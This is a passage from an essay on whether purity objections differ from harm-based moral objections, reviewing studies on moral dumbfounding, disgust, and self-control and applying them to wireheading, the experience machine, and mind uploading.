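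Some objectors will also refuse to pay. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, it granted the slave owners £20 million in compensation and gave the enslaved people nothing. Some abolitionists accepted this as the price of ending slavery, while others thought that paying the owners meant conceding that they had a right to own people. Their complaint was about the rights of slavery's victims, but someone who believes that wireheading is sacrilege can object in a similar way to paying the hedonists not to do it, because paying them implies that they were entitled to go ahead.

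## Do people who make purity objections really believe that nobody is harmed?

Someone who calls wireheading sacrilege, and refuses on principle to pay the hedonists to abstain, is supposed to grant that the wireheads flourish and that nobody has violated their rights. Some psychologists doubt that she really does, because they think anyone who calls a practice defiling believes it hurts somebody, even if she can't say so. If they are right, her objection is about welfare and needs no separate moral category. We can test it as we test other beliefs about harm, by looking for the victims and finding out how they fare. If she learned that nobody was harmed, she would have no objection left to trade or vote on.

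Dworkin suspected the opposite about abortion, that many people who talk about the rights of the fetus are really defending the sacredness of life. Both suspicions imply that people misdescribe their own objections, so asking them what they think is not enough.

### Haidt's foundations and the two siblings

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt is a leading defender of the view that purity objections are separate from objections about harm. He built on interviews by the anthropologist Richard Shweder, who asked people in Chicago and Brahmins in India about a range of acts. Both groups condemned unjustified violence, but only the Brahmins condemned a son who ate chicken shortly after his father's death, or a widow who ate fish. They thought the widow deserved punishment and that her act was wrong everywhere, even in private and even if the authorities allowed it. Psychologists at the time used these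 features to distinguish moral rules from conventions, such as not wearing pyjamas to school.

Haidt and his colleagues concluded that evolution has equipped people with several distinct moral mechanisms, or "foundations". The original version of moral foundations theory has five: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The purity foundation supposedly began as a defence against poison and disease, which made our ancestors recoil from bad food and corpses. Later it came to respond to symbolic contamination too, such as offences against God or the natural order. Its characteristic emotion is disgust. Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues (2022) give this history in *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, although they think the theory is wrong about purity.

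If Haidt is right, purity objections come from a different part of the mind than beliefs about harm, so they are not muddled versions of those beliefs. The best-known evidence comes from a study he published with two colleagues in 2000. They told 31 University of Virginia students a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday from college who decide to have sex once. The siblings use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Haidt wrote the story so that nobody in it is harmed.

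Most of the students said at once that it was wrong and then looked for a reason. Some mentioned inbreeding, and the interviewer reminded them that the siblings had used contraception. Others said the siblings would suffer emotionally, and the interviewer replied that they had not. The share of students who thought the act was acceptable rose from 20 per cent at the start to 32 per cent by the end. Many of the others said something like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong". Haidt called this moral dumbfounding. He thought a flash of revulsion had produced the judgment and the students had looked for reasons afterwards.

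The interview is close to the test for a purity objection, since the interviewer rules out one harm after another to see if the student still condemns the act. But a dumbfounded student is not quite a purity objector, because the student can no longer say what is wrong with the act, as a Catholic who condemns surrogacy can. The two would still have in common that they condemn an act without thinking it harmed anyone.

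### Did the students believe the story?

In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) suspected that the students had never accepted that the siblings were unharmed. They gave the story to 24 other students and asked them to rate how believable its details were, from 0 to 100. These students readily believed that the siblings would keep their secret (83 on average). They did not believe that the relationship would be unaffected (25), or that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them (20).

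That left the possibility that Haidt's interviewer had talked the students out of such doubts, so Royzman and colleagues repeated the interview with 28 students. Twenty-one condemned the siblings. The interviewer told nearly all of these that no harm "has occurred or will occur", and none of them changed their verdict. But they withdrew most of their reasons. On a list of possible harms, the average fell from about two reasons per student to fewer than one for every three students. Fifteen chose the statement that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong, which made them dumbfounded by Haidt's criteria. Yet when the interviewer asked whether they could believe that the act would have no bad consequences, all 21 said no.

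Royzman and colleagues pointed out the contradiction to 17 of them. All 17 agreed that they should not have withdrawn their reasons, and most said they had felt pressed to do so or had thought they were meant to answer as if no harm were possible. The assurances had changed what they were willing to say without changing their beliefs.

This makes it hard to identify purity objections by asking people to suppose that everybody flourishes. A philosopher can suppose it for the sake of argument, but many people seem to carry their ordinary beliefs into the imaginary case. They do this even with beliefs they have only just acquired from an experimenter. Royzman and colleagues describe a 1980 study in which participants read cases suggesting that willingness to take risks made people either better or worse at fighting fires. The experimenters then told them that the evidence was worthless, but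 the participants kept believing in the connection. Similarly, someone who says she would condemn wireheads "even if they were happy" may still be imagining them as unhappy.

In their last study, Royzman and colleagues tried to count the students who condemned the siblings without a reason. They surveyed 53 students over about six weeks and set aside those who did not believe that the siblings' act was harmless. They also set aside those who thought it wrong to break an established moral norm for fun even if nobody is harmed, since these students had a reason to condemn the siblings whatever the consequences. That left only 14 students, ten of whom had no objection to what the siblings did. When the researchers interviewed the other four, one withdrew her verdict, one gave up the principle that only harm matters, and one said he had been reporting what society thinks. Only the fourth kept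 condemning the act while admitting that he had no grounds, and one student out of 53 is statistically indistinguishable from none.

The count does not show that purity objections are equally rare, because Royzman and colleagues excluded people who think incest is wrong in itself. They counted that belief as a reason, but such people might well object on grounds of purity. In the survey, 42 per cent of the students said that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even without harm. When asked why, about 71 per cent of this group appealed to bad consequences in general, such as what would happen if people stopped respecting such norms. So roughly one student in eight held the view without appealing to consequences. Some of these may have been thinking of rights, since the question was about all moral norms.

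In another of Haidt's stories, which is closer to sacrilege, a woman cuts up an old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the rags. Royzman and colleagues put it to 26 students at the University of Pennsylvania, and 27 per cent called it morally wrong. These students made a purity objection, saying that the flag was a sacred symbol or stood for the nation's history, and did not look for a victim. Those who saw nothing wrong mostly pointed out that nobody was hurt. When Haidt used such stories in Philadelphia and Brazil in the early 1990s, poorer participants condemned the acts much more often than richer ones. So American undergraduates, on whom most of this argument rests, are probably among the people least likely to make purity objections.

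### The case for dumbfounding

McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or rationalizations*, defend Haidt's dumbfounding effect. They point out that Royzman and colleagues had four dumbfounded students out of 53 before the final interviews, more than chance would explain. The interviewers then told these four students that their answers were inconsistent and invited them to change their answers. This seems to have removed the dumbfounded answers through social pressure, which Royzman had blamed for producing such answers in Haidt's study.

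McHugh and colleagues' more important complaint is that people will endorse a reason if somebody offers them one. A student who ticks a box saying that the siblings might be hurt has not shown that this is why she condemns them. In one study, the researchers therefore counted a participant's condemnation as reasoned only if she had both endorsed the reason and mentioned it in her own words. In another, she also had to apply it consistently. For example, if she condemns the siblings because sex might spoil their friendship, she should have some doubts about siblings who risk their friendship by going into business together. Few participants met all three requirements for harm, and many of the rest admitted to having no reason.

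I think the higher standard is too high. People are inconsistent even about harms they clearly believe in, as when a smoker worries about pesticides, and many have reasons they don't think to write down. But McHugh and colleagues are right that people can condemn an act and believe it is harmful without basing the condemnation on that belief. Royzman's method can't distinguish these cases from ones where the condemnation does rest on the belief.

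Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, suggest a reason for condemning Julie and Mark that Haidt's interviewer never answered, which is that they took a reckless risk. We blame a drunk driver even if he gets home safely, because he might have killed someone. Similarly, Julie and Mark could not have known beforehand that the night would bring them closer, so someone can accept the whole story and still blame them for taking the risk.

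In Stanley and colleagues' first experiment, 238 Americans read a milder version of the Julie and Mark story, in which the two are first cousins, and a story in which a laboratory assistant cooks and eats flesh from a donated corpse that is about to be cremated. Participants who thought it more likely that harm could have resulted also tended to think the act more wrong. The correlation was 0.64 for the cousins story and 0.42 for the cannibalism story, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The researchers found similar correlations in two further experiments, which used six stories in total.

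Participants in those experiments also reported how disgusted they felt, and in five of the six stories disgust tracked the moral verdict more closely than risk did. For the story about the cousins, the figures were 0.80 for disgust and 0.61 for risk. This doesn't refute the risk explanation, since people may be disgusted partly because they think an act is wrong, but it gives little support to the idea that reasons shape these verdicts more than feelings do.

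A correlation can't show which rating influences the other, so Stanley and colleagues ran a last experiment with 636 people. Half read three ways the act could have done harm, such as the cousins' family finding out. The rest read three irrelevant ways the events could have gone differently, such as the cousins going to Switzerland. Thinking about harm raised average condemnation of the cousins from 4.57 to 5.04 on a seven-point scale, and of the laboratory assistant's cannibalism from 6.11 to 6.46. So beliefs about risk affect condemnation, but only slightly. People who had read only irrelevant alternatives, such as the assistant leaving work at a different time, still rated her act above 6 on average. Either they had already thought of the risks, or most of their condemnation came from something other than beliefs about risk.

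### Gray's theory that moral judgment runs through harm

The psychologist Kurt Gray makes a much more general claim than Royzman or Stanley. In his theory of dyadic morality, people judge an act immoral to the extent that they perceive someone intentionally damaging a vulnerable victim. The victim need not be real, as long as the person judging perceives one. In this theory, cultures disagree about morality because they disagree about who can be hurt and by what. The Brahmins in Shweder's interviews believed that a son who ate chicken would keep his father's soul from reaching the afterlife. They therefore believed that the rule against eating it protected someone from a terrible injury, although to a visitor from Chicago it looks like a rule about food.

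Gray and colleagues support the theory by showing that people see harm in acts that researchers designed to be harmless. When participants rated Haidt's examples of harm and impurity on both qualities, the two ratings correlated at 0.89, and participants rated the harmful acts as more impure than the supposedly impure ones. In another experiment, participants who had read about someone rubbing faeces on a Bible rated a child as showing more suffering.

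The experiment with the Bible supports the theory only awkwardly, because the child was not plausibly a victim of what happened to the book. Participants seem to have condemned the act and then let that affect what they saw. Gray's theory allows for this. According to *The theory of dyadic morality*, harm and immorality reinforce each other, so an act that people judge immoral also comes to seem harmful. Royzman and colleagues also concede that some of their students may have inferred from the wrongness of the siblings' act that the siblings were bound to suffer for it somehow.

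Purity objections are much harder to test because believing an act is harmful can lead people to condemn it, and condemning it can lead them to believe it is harmful. Suppose an objector believes that wireheads are secretly miserable, and we show her that they are not. If that belief caused her condemnation, she should now stop condemning wireheading. If the condemnation caused the belief, she will find another harm, perhaps to the wireheads' makers or to children who hear about them. The obvious test would be to convince people who condemn an act that it is harmless and see whether they stop condemning it. Royzman's interviewer tried something like this but failed to convince people that the act was harmless.

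### Nine meanings of "purity"

Gray and colleagues also dispute that purity is a single concept. They reviewed 158 psychology papers from 1990 to 2019 that define moral purity and found about nine different meanings. The average definition combined three or four of them.

| Meaning of purity | Papers | An example of what researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Not doing disgusting things | 137 | Doing something revolting that harms nobody |
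| Avoiding germs and contamination | 129 | Eating rotten meat |
| Chastity and sexual taboos | 124 | Sex between siblings |
| Keeping to the natural order | 87 | Doing something "unnatural" |
| Respecting God | 81 | Not following religious beliefs |
| Integrity of the soul | 79 | Signing a paper that sells one's soul |
| Self-control | 40 | Failing to control one's desires |
| Being moral in general | 37 | Recalling an unethical deed |
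| Keeping one's thoughts clean | 24 | Meditating to keep out impure thoughts |

Three quarters of the definitions contrasted purity with harm, openly or by implication. Gray and colleagues think this explains why the definitions vary so much. If purity is whatever people condemn that isn't obviously harmful, it will be as varied as the set of animals that are not cats. This variety also makes theories about purity hard to refute, because a researcher whose prediction fails for one meaning can switch to another. In 116 of the papers, the meanings of purity in the definition did not fully match those in the measurements.

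The results also depend on which examples are used. A standard questionnaire asks about chastity and God's approval, so religious conservatives get high scores and seem to care about purity more than liberals do. Questions about environmental pollution can reverse the result. Many of the stories are also bizarre, such as one about eating pizza off a corpse. People may think badly of anyone who does something so strange, and expect him to break other rules. Wireheads and uploads are bizarre to most people too, so some of the hostility to them may fade as they become familiar, as hostility to interracial marriage did.

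Haidt's theory needs a mechanism, and disgust was the obvious candidate. If disgust drives purity judgments, making people feel disgusted should make them harsher about impurity in particular. Researchers have tried to induce disgust with dirty desks, unpleasant videos and a spray that smells of flatulence. A meta-analysis that Gray and colleagues cite found that the average effect on moral judgments of all kinds was tiny, about a tenth of a standard deviation, and roughly zero after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. In an experiment that Gray and colleagues also describe, propranolol, a drug that dampens bodily arousal, did not directly make people more lenient about impurity.

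The review calls for some caution because its writers are defending a rival theory and sorted the definitions themselves, though they published all 158 so that others could check. Its findings are also a bigger problem for psychologists who say that a purity mechanism *causes* condemnation, since that claim requires purity to be a single thing, than for philosophers who use purity objections as a category. The philosophical category is also defined partly by what it leaves out, because it covers the condemnations that remain when nobody has been harmed or wronged, but these can have many different sources. We should therefore not expect people who make such objections to agree with each other. Someone who condemns wireheading as unnatural may accept a natural plant that has the same effect, while someone who condemns it as a failure of self-control will object to the plant just as much.

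### What people mean by "harmful"

Someone asked to rate how harmful it is to clean a bathroom with the flag may think the act is disgraceful but have no way to say so on the questionnaire. They might well give it a high harm rating to register their disapproval. If many participants do this, a correlation between ratings of harm and immorality shows only that both measure disapproval, not that participants believe anyone is harmed.

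Piazza, Sousa and colleagues (2019), in *Which appraisals are foundational to moral judgment?*, argue that earlier research had failed to separate harm from injustice, although one often occurs without the other. For example, a judge who sends a burglar to prison makes him suffer on purpose, but people who think the burglar deserves it do not think the judge has done wrong. In four studies, Piazza and colleagues measured harm, meaning pain and suffering, separately from injustice. According to a summary on the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, perceived injustice contributed most to judgments that an act was wrong. Other factors also contributed, which is a problem for Gray, but the results are a problem for Haidt too, because some of his five foundations added little or nothing of their own.

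Edward Royzman later also criticized Gray, on different grounds. He and Samuel Borislow tested the conditions that psychologists had proposed for when a harmful act counts as immoral. For every condition, they found harmful acts that met it but that participants did not condemn. *The deflationary model of harm and moral wrongdoing*, a reply from proponents of the injustice view, objects that Royzman and Borislow never asked participants whether the acts were unjust.

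This criticism most weakens the correlation of 0.89, which depends on what participants understood by general words like "harmful" and "impure". It affects Royzman's questions about Julie and Mark much less, because they asked whether particular things would happen, such as the siblings' relationship getting worse. Stanley's question about the likelihood of "harmful consequences" falls in between.

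If injustice matters most, most condemnation is still on somebody's behalf, but it is closer to an objection about rights than one about welfare. Evidence that wireheads are happy would then do little to satisfy the objectors, who would want to know who decided that these minds should exist and whether that decision was fair to the minds.

### The self-control account

In *Moral disciplining*, Léo Fitouchi, Jean-Baptiste André and Nicolas Baumard offer an explanation, different from both Haidt's and Gray's, of what they call puritanical morality, the condemnation of pleasures such as drink, gluttony, masturbation, immodest dress and wild dancing. They argue that cooperation benefits people only in the long run, so keeping a bargain requires resisting the temptation to cheat now. People therefore have an interest in whether their neighbours can control themselves, and they believe that indulging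 in bodily pleasure weakens this ability. They condemn the glutton, even though overeating itself hurts nobody else, because they expect it to make him a worse neighbour.

On this account, a purity objection to pleasure is a belief about indirect harm to other people. Devlin reasoned similarly when he asked what would become of a society where half the population got drunk every night. Haidt, by contrast, would say that the objectors are responding to the glutton's own degradation, not to any effect on cooperation.

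Fitouchi and Nettle tested the account in *Harmless bodily pleasures are moralized* (2025), using five experiments with more than 3,000 participants in all. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

In Study 1, about 400 people read about a man called Max. Some read that he had recently become lazier and more gluttonous, and others that he had become less so. Participants then answered four questions about how the change would affect his willingness to cooperate, as described in *A new dataset*, a chapter from Nettle's online statistics course. They thought the indulgent Max would become more likely to cheat. Studies 2a and 2b followed the same plan, and the three studies together covered sex, food, alcohol and inactivity, always in forms that harmed nobody else. In all three, a statistical analysis indicated that participants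 expected more cheating because they expected less self-control.

Study 3 asked participants about a whole village instead of one person. They judged that if the village relaxed its rules on sex, food and alcohol, its people would control themselves less and cooperate less. But they viewed enforcing puritanical prohibitions even more negatively. So people can believe that a pleasure damages social life and still think a ban would be worse, much as Devlin did about adultery.

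In Study 4, Fitouchi and Nettle tested whether participants distrusted the indulgent Max only because they took his new habits as a sign of the character he had always had. They described to participants a scientific experiment in which one group had to increase their bodily pleasures and a psychologically similar group did not, so the habits could not reveal a difference in character. Participants still expected the indulgent group to lose self-control and to cheat more.

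Across the studies, people who expected indulgence to have these effects were also more likely to condemn it. This evidence bears most directly on purity objections, but it is the weakest because it is a correlation. Fitouchi and Nettle varied what Max did, but they did not vary what participants believed about self-control to see whether condemnation changed with it. Someone who already despised gluttony might expect a glutton to cheat, just as Royzman's students may have expected the siblings to suffer because they had done wrong.

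Commentators had other doubts about the original proposal, which predicts that people will condemn victimless excesses because they weaken self-control and admire restraint because it strengthens it. Critics replied that several examples go against both predictions, and they questioned whether self-control and cooperation go together in general. Everyday cases give some reason for this doubt. A patient embezzler may need a lot of self-control. People who spend whole weekends watching television show little discipline but rarely face moral outrage for it. A long drunken dinner can leave the guests more willing to trust each other. Another group of commentators agreed that people all over the world condemn harmless pleasures, but thought the proposal's account of how pleasure affects people was too one-sided.

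A defender can answer some of this by saying that the account depends on people's beliefs about self-control, whether or not those beliefs are true. But it would still leave many purity objections unexplained, and Fitouchi and Nettle claim only to explain some of them. Burning a holy book or cleaning a bathroom with a flag doesn't require weak self-control. Mind uploading need not involve any pleasure. Julie and Mark showed considerable self-control, since they planned ahead, used two kinds of contraception and stopped after one night.

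Wireheading, on the other hand, fits the self-control account well. A person with an electrode that delivers bliss whenever he likes looks like the extreme case of indulgence, and neighbours who expected him to stop working or keeping promises would probably be right. But minds in distant galaxies that do nothing but feel bliss never make bargains, so they cannot break them. If the self-control account explains why people recoil from these minds, the reaction is a habit that makes sense among neighbours but doesn't apply to this case.

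### Testing the belief and judging the objection

All these explanations concern what people believe is harmful, and those beliefs can be wrong. Nettle's course text makes this point about Max, noting that there is no evidence that eating a lot makes anyone a bad cooperator. Researchers could look for such evidence, and could follow people who use a pleasure-giving device to see whether they keep their promises. But nobody can check whether a son's dinner has kept his father's soul from the afterlife. So even if every purity objection were really a belief about harm, only some would be testable, and most of the religious ones, which people tend to hold most firmly, would not be. People dividing resources would still have to decide what to do about sincere beliefs in harms that outsiders think are imaginary.

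The origin of a judgment also doesn't settle whether it is true. Even if Fitouchi is right that people recoil from the blissful galaxies because of a mental habit that evolved to spot unreliable partners, the galaxies could still be degrading. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to conclude otherwise from the habit's origin. A man who believes a bridge is unsafe because of a dream may be right, but the dream gives nobody a reason to stay off it. Similarly, if the habit responds to harmless pleasures as readily as to anything degrading, the revulsion it produces is not the warning that Kass took it to be, and an objector needs some other argument.

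Critics of purity should be careful with this reasoning, because concern about harm also evolved. Noticing injuries and resenting the people who caused them was obviously useful to our ancestors, but nobody infers from this that cruelty is acceptable. A hedonist can reply that she has better evidence in the case of pain, since anyone who has burned a hand knows directly what is bad about it. Purity objectors sometimes say that they see degradation just as directly. But everyone who can feel pain has reason to want the burning to stop, whereas many people see nothing degrading in the blissful galaxies.

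## Wireheading and mind uploading: how much of the objection is about welfare

People who call the blissful galaxies degrading usually hold other beliefs about them too, such as that the minds there lead empty lives. People who condemn mind uploading may likewise believe that an upload feels nothing, or that uploading kills the person. These beliefs concern welfare or killing, so we have to suppose them false to find out how much of the condemnation is a purity objection.

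### Electrodes and the experience machine

Research on wireheading began with a misplaced electrode in the early 1950s. James Olds, then at McGill University, was passing current into a rat's brain when he noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had received the current. In 1954 he and Peter Milner reported the first experiments in which rats could switch the current on with a lever. The rats soon stopped pressing the lever once it stopped delivering current.

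A human case followed in 1986, when Russell Portenoy and his colleagues described a woman whose brain electrode, implanted to relieve chronic pain, also gave her erotic pleasure. At worst she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial. Concern for her and her family is an obvious reason to object. The wireheads in philosophers' examples have no such injuries and no families to neglect, so an objection to them needs other grounds.

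Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted while you floated in a tank. He gave several reasons for refusing to spend your life there, and they seem to be about more than welfare. He thought people want to do things as well as feel as if they were doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has floated in the tank for years is "an indeterminate blob", neither brave nor cowardly, so plugging in is "a kind of suicide". And the machine would confine them to a world no deeper than other people can invent.

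Nozick was mainly talking about welfare, even though "blob" sounds like contempt. In a later book he said the question was whether a life on the machine would be the very best life, and philosophers have usually taken this to mean best for the person living it. He thought contact with reality was important "whether or not we desire it", which puts it on an objective list. He also had no objection to using the machine for a while, and thought its pleasures acceptable "in limited doses". He probably wouldn't have allowed this if he had thought the machine defiled its users.

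Unlike a person in Nozick's tank, a wirehead has no illusions. She feels bliss without believing that she has written a novel or that anyone loves her. The complaint that she lives in a dream world therefore fails, but the complaint that she is a blob becomes stronger, because she does not even feel as if she is doing anything.

### How good a wirehead's life is

Most forms of hedonism imply that the wirehead could hardly be better off. Mill, however, thought some pleasures higher than others, and thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. If the electrode delivers only lower pleasures, a follower of Mill can think the wirehead badly off. But an engineer who could produce any pleasure could presumably produce the higher ones, such as the delight of understanding a proof.

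The wirehead lacks most of the goods on an objective list, but she has a vast amount of pleasure, which is usually on the list too. How well off she is therefore depends on how the goods combine. Suppose a wirehead has 100 units of pleasure and nothing else, while an ordinary person has 10 units each of pleasure, knowledge and friendship. If we add the goods, the wirehead scores 100 and the ordinary person 30. If we multiply them, as in Forethought's toy model of the future, the wirehead scores zero and the ordinary person 1,000.

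Neither method makes the wirehead's life worse than no life at all. To do that, the list would have to include things that are bad for people in themselves, such as pain or false beliefs, and the wirehead has neither. So an objective-list theorist can easily call galaxies full of blissful wireheads a waste, but will find it harder to object to them for the wireheads' sake.

Desire theorists have to decide which of a person's desires count. Portenoy's patient badly wanted more stimulation whenever she had the device, yet several times she begged her family to limit her access to it, and then demanded it back. Parfit gave a clearer example, an imaginary drug that brings no pleasure. You wake every morning with an overwhelming desire for an injection, and you always have a supply. If each satisfied desire makes a life better, the drug improves yours enormously. Parfit expected almost nobody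 to want it, and suggested counting only people's preferences about their lives, or parts of their lives, considered as a whole.

Parfit's suggestion implies that an electrode harms a novelist who wanted a life of writing, no matter how much she later craves the current. But a mind newly built for bliss may have no view of its life as a whole. We could ask what it would want if it understood friendship and art, but to understand them it would have to become a very different mind, whose wishes might be no guide to what is good for the original one.

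Nozick's case is also awkward for desire theorists. They usually say it doesn't threaten their view, because most people want to live in reality and the machine would frustrate that desire. Bramble's *The Experience Machine* (2016) questions this. One reason for doubt, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, is that a minority of people would like to plug in. A desire theorist has to say that those people would be better off plugged in, which is what critics of hedonism find hard to believe.

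### Contempt for a life that is good to live

Some people would despise the wirehead's life even if it really were good for the wirehead. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Callicles maintains that the best life is one of large appetites fully satisfied. Socrates asks him about a man with an itch who can scratch it all his life, and Callicles has to agree that this man would live happily. When Socrates moves on to coarser pleasures, Callicles tells him he should be ashamed to bring them up. Callicles sticks to his theory, if only for consistency, but plainly finds such a life disgraceful.

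It is not obvious who deserves the contempt. We may think less of a novelist who gives up her work for an electrode, but a mind newly built for bliss is more like an oyster, which we don't despise for lacking ambition. To despise the new mind, we would have to judge it by human standards. Otherwise, the contempt must be for its makers, who could have built a mind like Socrates's instead.

Contempt is also weaker than what the distant objectors express. The philosopher John Rawls imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and accepted that a good life for him would centre on doing so. Many people would find that life absurd, but hardly anyone would call a planet of grass-counters an abomination. Someone who calls a planet of wireheads an abomination must think that wireheading violates something, and still has to explain what it violates.

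A hedonist can borrow the self-control account and reply that contempt for pleasure-seekers is a habit that makes sense among neighbours but misleads us here. Silverstein's *In Defense of Happiness* (2000) defends hedonism differently, arguing that the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires, including the desire to live in reality. If so, the fact that people refuse the machine doesn't show that anything besides pleasure is good for them. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this assumes that pleasure drives all human motivation, and people who turn down a lifetime of bliss look like a counterexample.

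Some hedonists can consistently feel contempt for wireheads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes ethical hedonism as the claim that only pleasure has value, which leaves nothing bad about a blissful life. But someone who thinks only that pleasure is all that is good *for* anyone can still find some blissful lives contemptible, just as Temkin's hedonist could value justice. She can't explain her contempt by saying that wireheads miss out on love or understanding, though, because on her view they are no worse off without them.

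### What surveys about the machine measure

Nozick expected readers to refuse the machine, and most do. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave the original case to 79 first-year students, 66 of whom (84 per cent) preferred reality. But about a third of those who refused seemed to reject part of the scenario, for example by worrying that the machine would not work properly. Others mentioned responsibilities to other people, although Nozick had asked readers to set these aside. In a 2018 comparison by the philosopher Guido Löhr, philosophers who chose reality were no better than laypeople at accepting the scenario as described.

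The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that people were mainly attached to the life they already had. In 2010 he asked students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had taken place inside a machine, and to decide whether to leave. Each version of the question went to 24 students. Only three chose to leave when their real life was in a maximum security prison, and half did when it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. If people cared greatly about living in reality, we would expect many more of them to choose Monaco. De Brigard attributed the results to status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he also mentions risk aversion.

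Basil Smith objected to these experiments on the grounds that leaving the machine would also mean losing one's relationships. A man who stays for his friends' sake is not being irrational. Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that De Brigard's version favours the machine just as Nozick's favours reality, because staying in the machine is now the status quo.

Weijers tried to remove status quo bias in both directions by asking about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. Of about 80 students, 55 per cent said that Boris should choose the machine for the rest of his life, compared with 16 per cent who would have entered Nozick's machine themselves. Weijers also tested intermediate versions. Judging by those results, removing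 status quo bias accounted for about 12 points of the roughly 40-point shift, or less than a third. Choosing for a stranger accounted for another 12, and rewriting Nozick's story to remove distractions accounted for the other 16.

In Weijers's story the machine also offers Boris much more pleasure, so those who chose it for him may have thought that reality matters but pleasure matters more. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 people recruited online. Seventy-three of them said he should choose real life.

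The Internet Encyclopedia objects that Rowland's participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. The encyclopedia's more serious objection is that even someone who is almost sure that only pleasure matters should choose reality if she would lose no pleasure by doing so, in case she is wrong. So the result suggests that people give reality some value, but it doesn't show how much pleasure they would give up for it.

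In all these stories the person loses contact with the world. Hindriks and Douven (2018) tested a pill that changes how people feel but leaves their perception of the world intact. In their study, 29 per cent accepted the machine and 53 per cent the pill. Someone who takes the pill can keep her friends and her work, so it comes closer than the machine to testing direct stimulation without an empty life. Nearly half still refused it. They may agree with Nozick that happiness should be a fitting response to one's life, and someone on the pill might feel cheerful at a funeral. But a person could object to such cheerfulness as bad for whoever feels it or as merely unseemly, and the percentages do not distinguish these objections.

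Inglis (2021) ran the survey closest to the blissful galaxies, asking participants at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being uses a machine that gives a constant high like that of heroin, with no virtual world. Only 5.3 per cent agreed that this was a good future to aim for. Status quo bias may have lowered this figure, since everyone alive would have to give up their present life. The question also covered the future as a whole, so participants could have said no because they thought the users would be badly off, because they objected to imposing one way of life on everybody, or because they found the scene disgusting.

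Weijers and Rowland, by contrast, asked what would be best for Boris himself, so the preference that remains when happiness is equal is evidence that people think contact with reality is good for a person. To measure contempt, researchers would have to find people who agree that a wirehead's life is good for the wirehead and ask them whether they still see anything wrong with it.

### Three objections to uploading

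With uploading, much more depends on facts about minds. An objector may say that the upload is not conscious, that the original person dies, or that the act defiles human nature.

The philosopher David Chalmers argues that an upload could be conscious. He imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons with chips, one at a time. Each chip does exactly what its neuron did, so she keeps behaving normally. If her consciousness disappeared along the way, it would have to vanish suddenly with a single neuron or fade while she kept sincerely reporting vivid experiences. Chalmers finds both unlikely. John Searle thought the patient might instead notice the loss but be unable to report it. As her sight failed, she might want to cry out that she was going blind, but hear her own voice calmly say that she saw a red object.

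If uploads feel nothing, a galaxy full of them contains no welfare, and someone who destroyed her brain to become one will never feel anything again. This objection is about welfare, and it disappears if uploads are conscious.

Even a conscious upload might not be the same person. Parfit imagines a machine on Earth that records every cell of your body and then destroys the body, while another machine builds a replica on Mars. An improved machine makes the replica without destroying you. You can talk to the replica, and it seems clear that you are the one still on Earth, so it is hard to see how destroying you could have turned the replica into you. Parfit answered that identity is not what matters, and that having a replica with your memories and character is about as good as ordinary survival. People who think that each of us is a living animal will say that you died when your body was destroyed.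 On their view, uploading someone this way by force is killing, and someone who chooses it commits suicide, perhaps without realising it.

To set both objections aside, suppose a woman agrees to let surgeons preserve and scan her brain after she dies, and she dies in her sleep at ninety. Nobody has shortened her life. The upload is conscious, remembers her childhood, loves her grandchildren and is glad to exist, and the law protects it from being copied or deleted. Even if the upload is a new person, nobody seems worse off or wronged. Someone who still condemns what the surgeons did has a purity objection. They may think that a human being is essentially a creature of flesh, or that people ought to accept death.

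The upload can also write novels and make friends, so all three families of welfare theory can count its life as good. Wireheading is different, because people who agree on every fact about a wirehead's mind can still disagree about whether its life is good if they hold different theories of welfare. Once people agree that an upload is conscious and is the same person, they have much less left to disagree about, apart from purity.

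Observation may never settle those facts, since an upload would say it was conscious and had survived whether or not it was true. But we can still learn what an objector cares about by varying how much the person being uploaded stands to lose. Suppose a man thinks he has a 40 per cent chance of surviving as an upload. If he is thirty and healthy, he risks about fifty years of life, but if he will otherwise die tomorrow, he risks only a day. Someone who objects because uploading may kill him should object much less in the second case, whereas someone who thinks it defiles human nature has no such reason to object less.

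### Who condemns uploading

The psychologist Michael Laakasuo and his collaborators have studied who condemns uploading. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with 952 participants: 268 Americans online, 160 and then 221 visitors to a large public library in Finland, and 303 Finnish students online. Participants read about a scientist who puts tiny machines into his body, which replace his neurons one by one and copy the function of each to a computer. When the machines have finished and shut down, his body falls limp, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants then said, for example, how immoral his actions were and whether he deserved punishment.

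In all four studies, people who scored higher on a questionnaire about purity condemned the scientist more. Among the Americans, each extra point on the seven-point purity scale was associated with about a quarter of a point more condemnation, after controlling for religiosity and interest in science fiction. People who knew and liked science fiction consistently approved more. Religious Americans disapproved more, but among the Finns religiosity made no difference after controlling for moral values.

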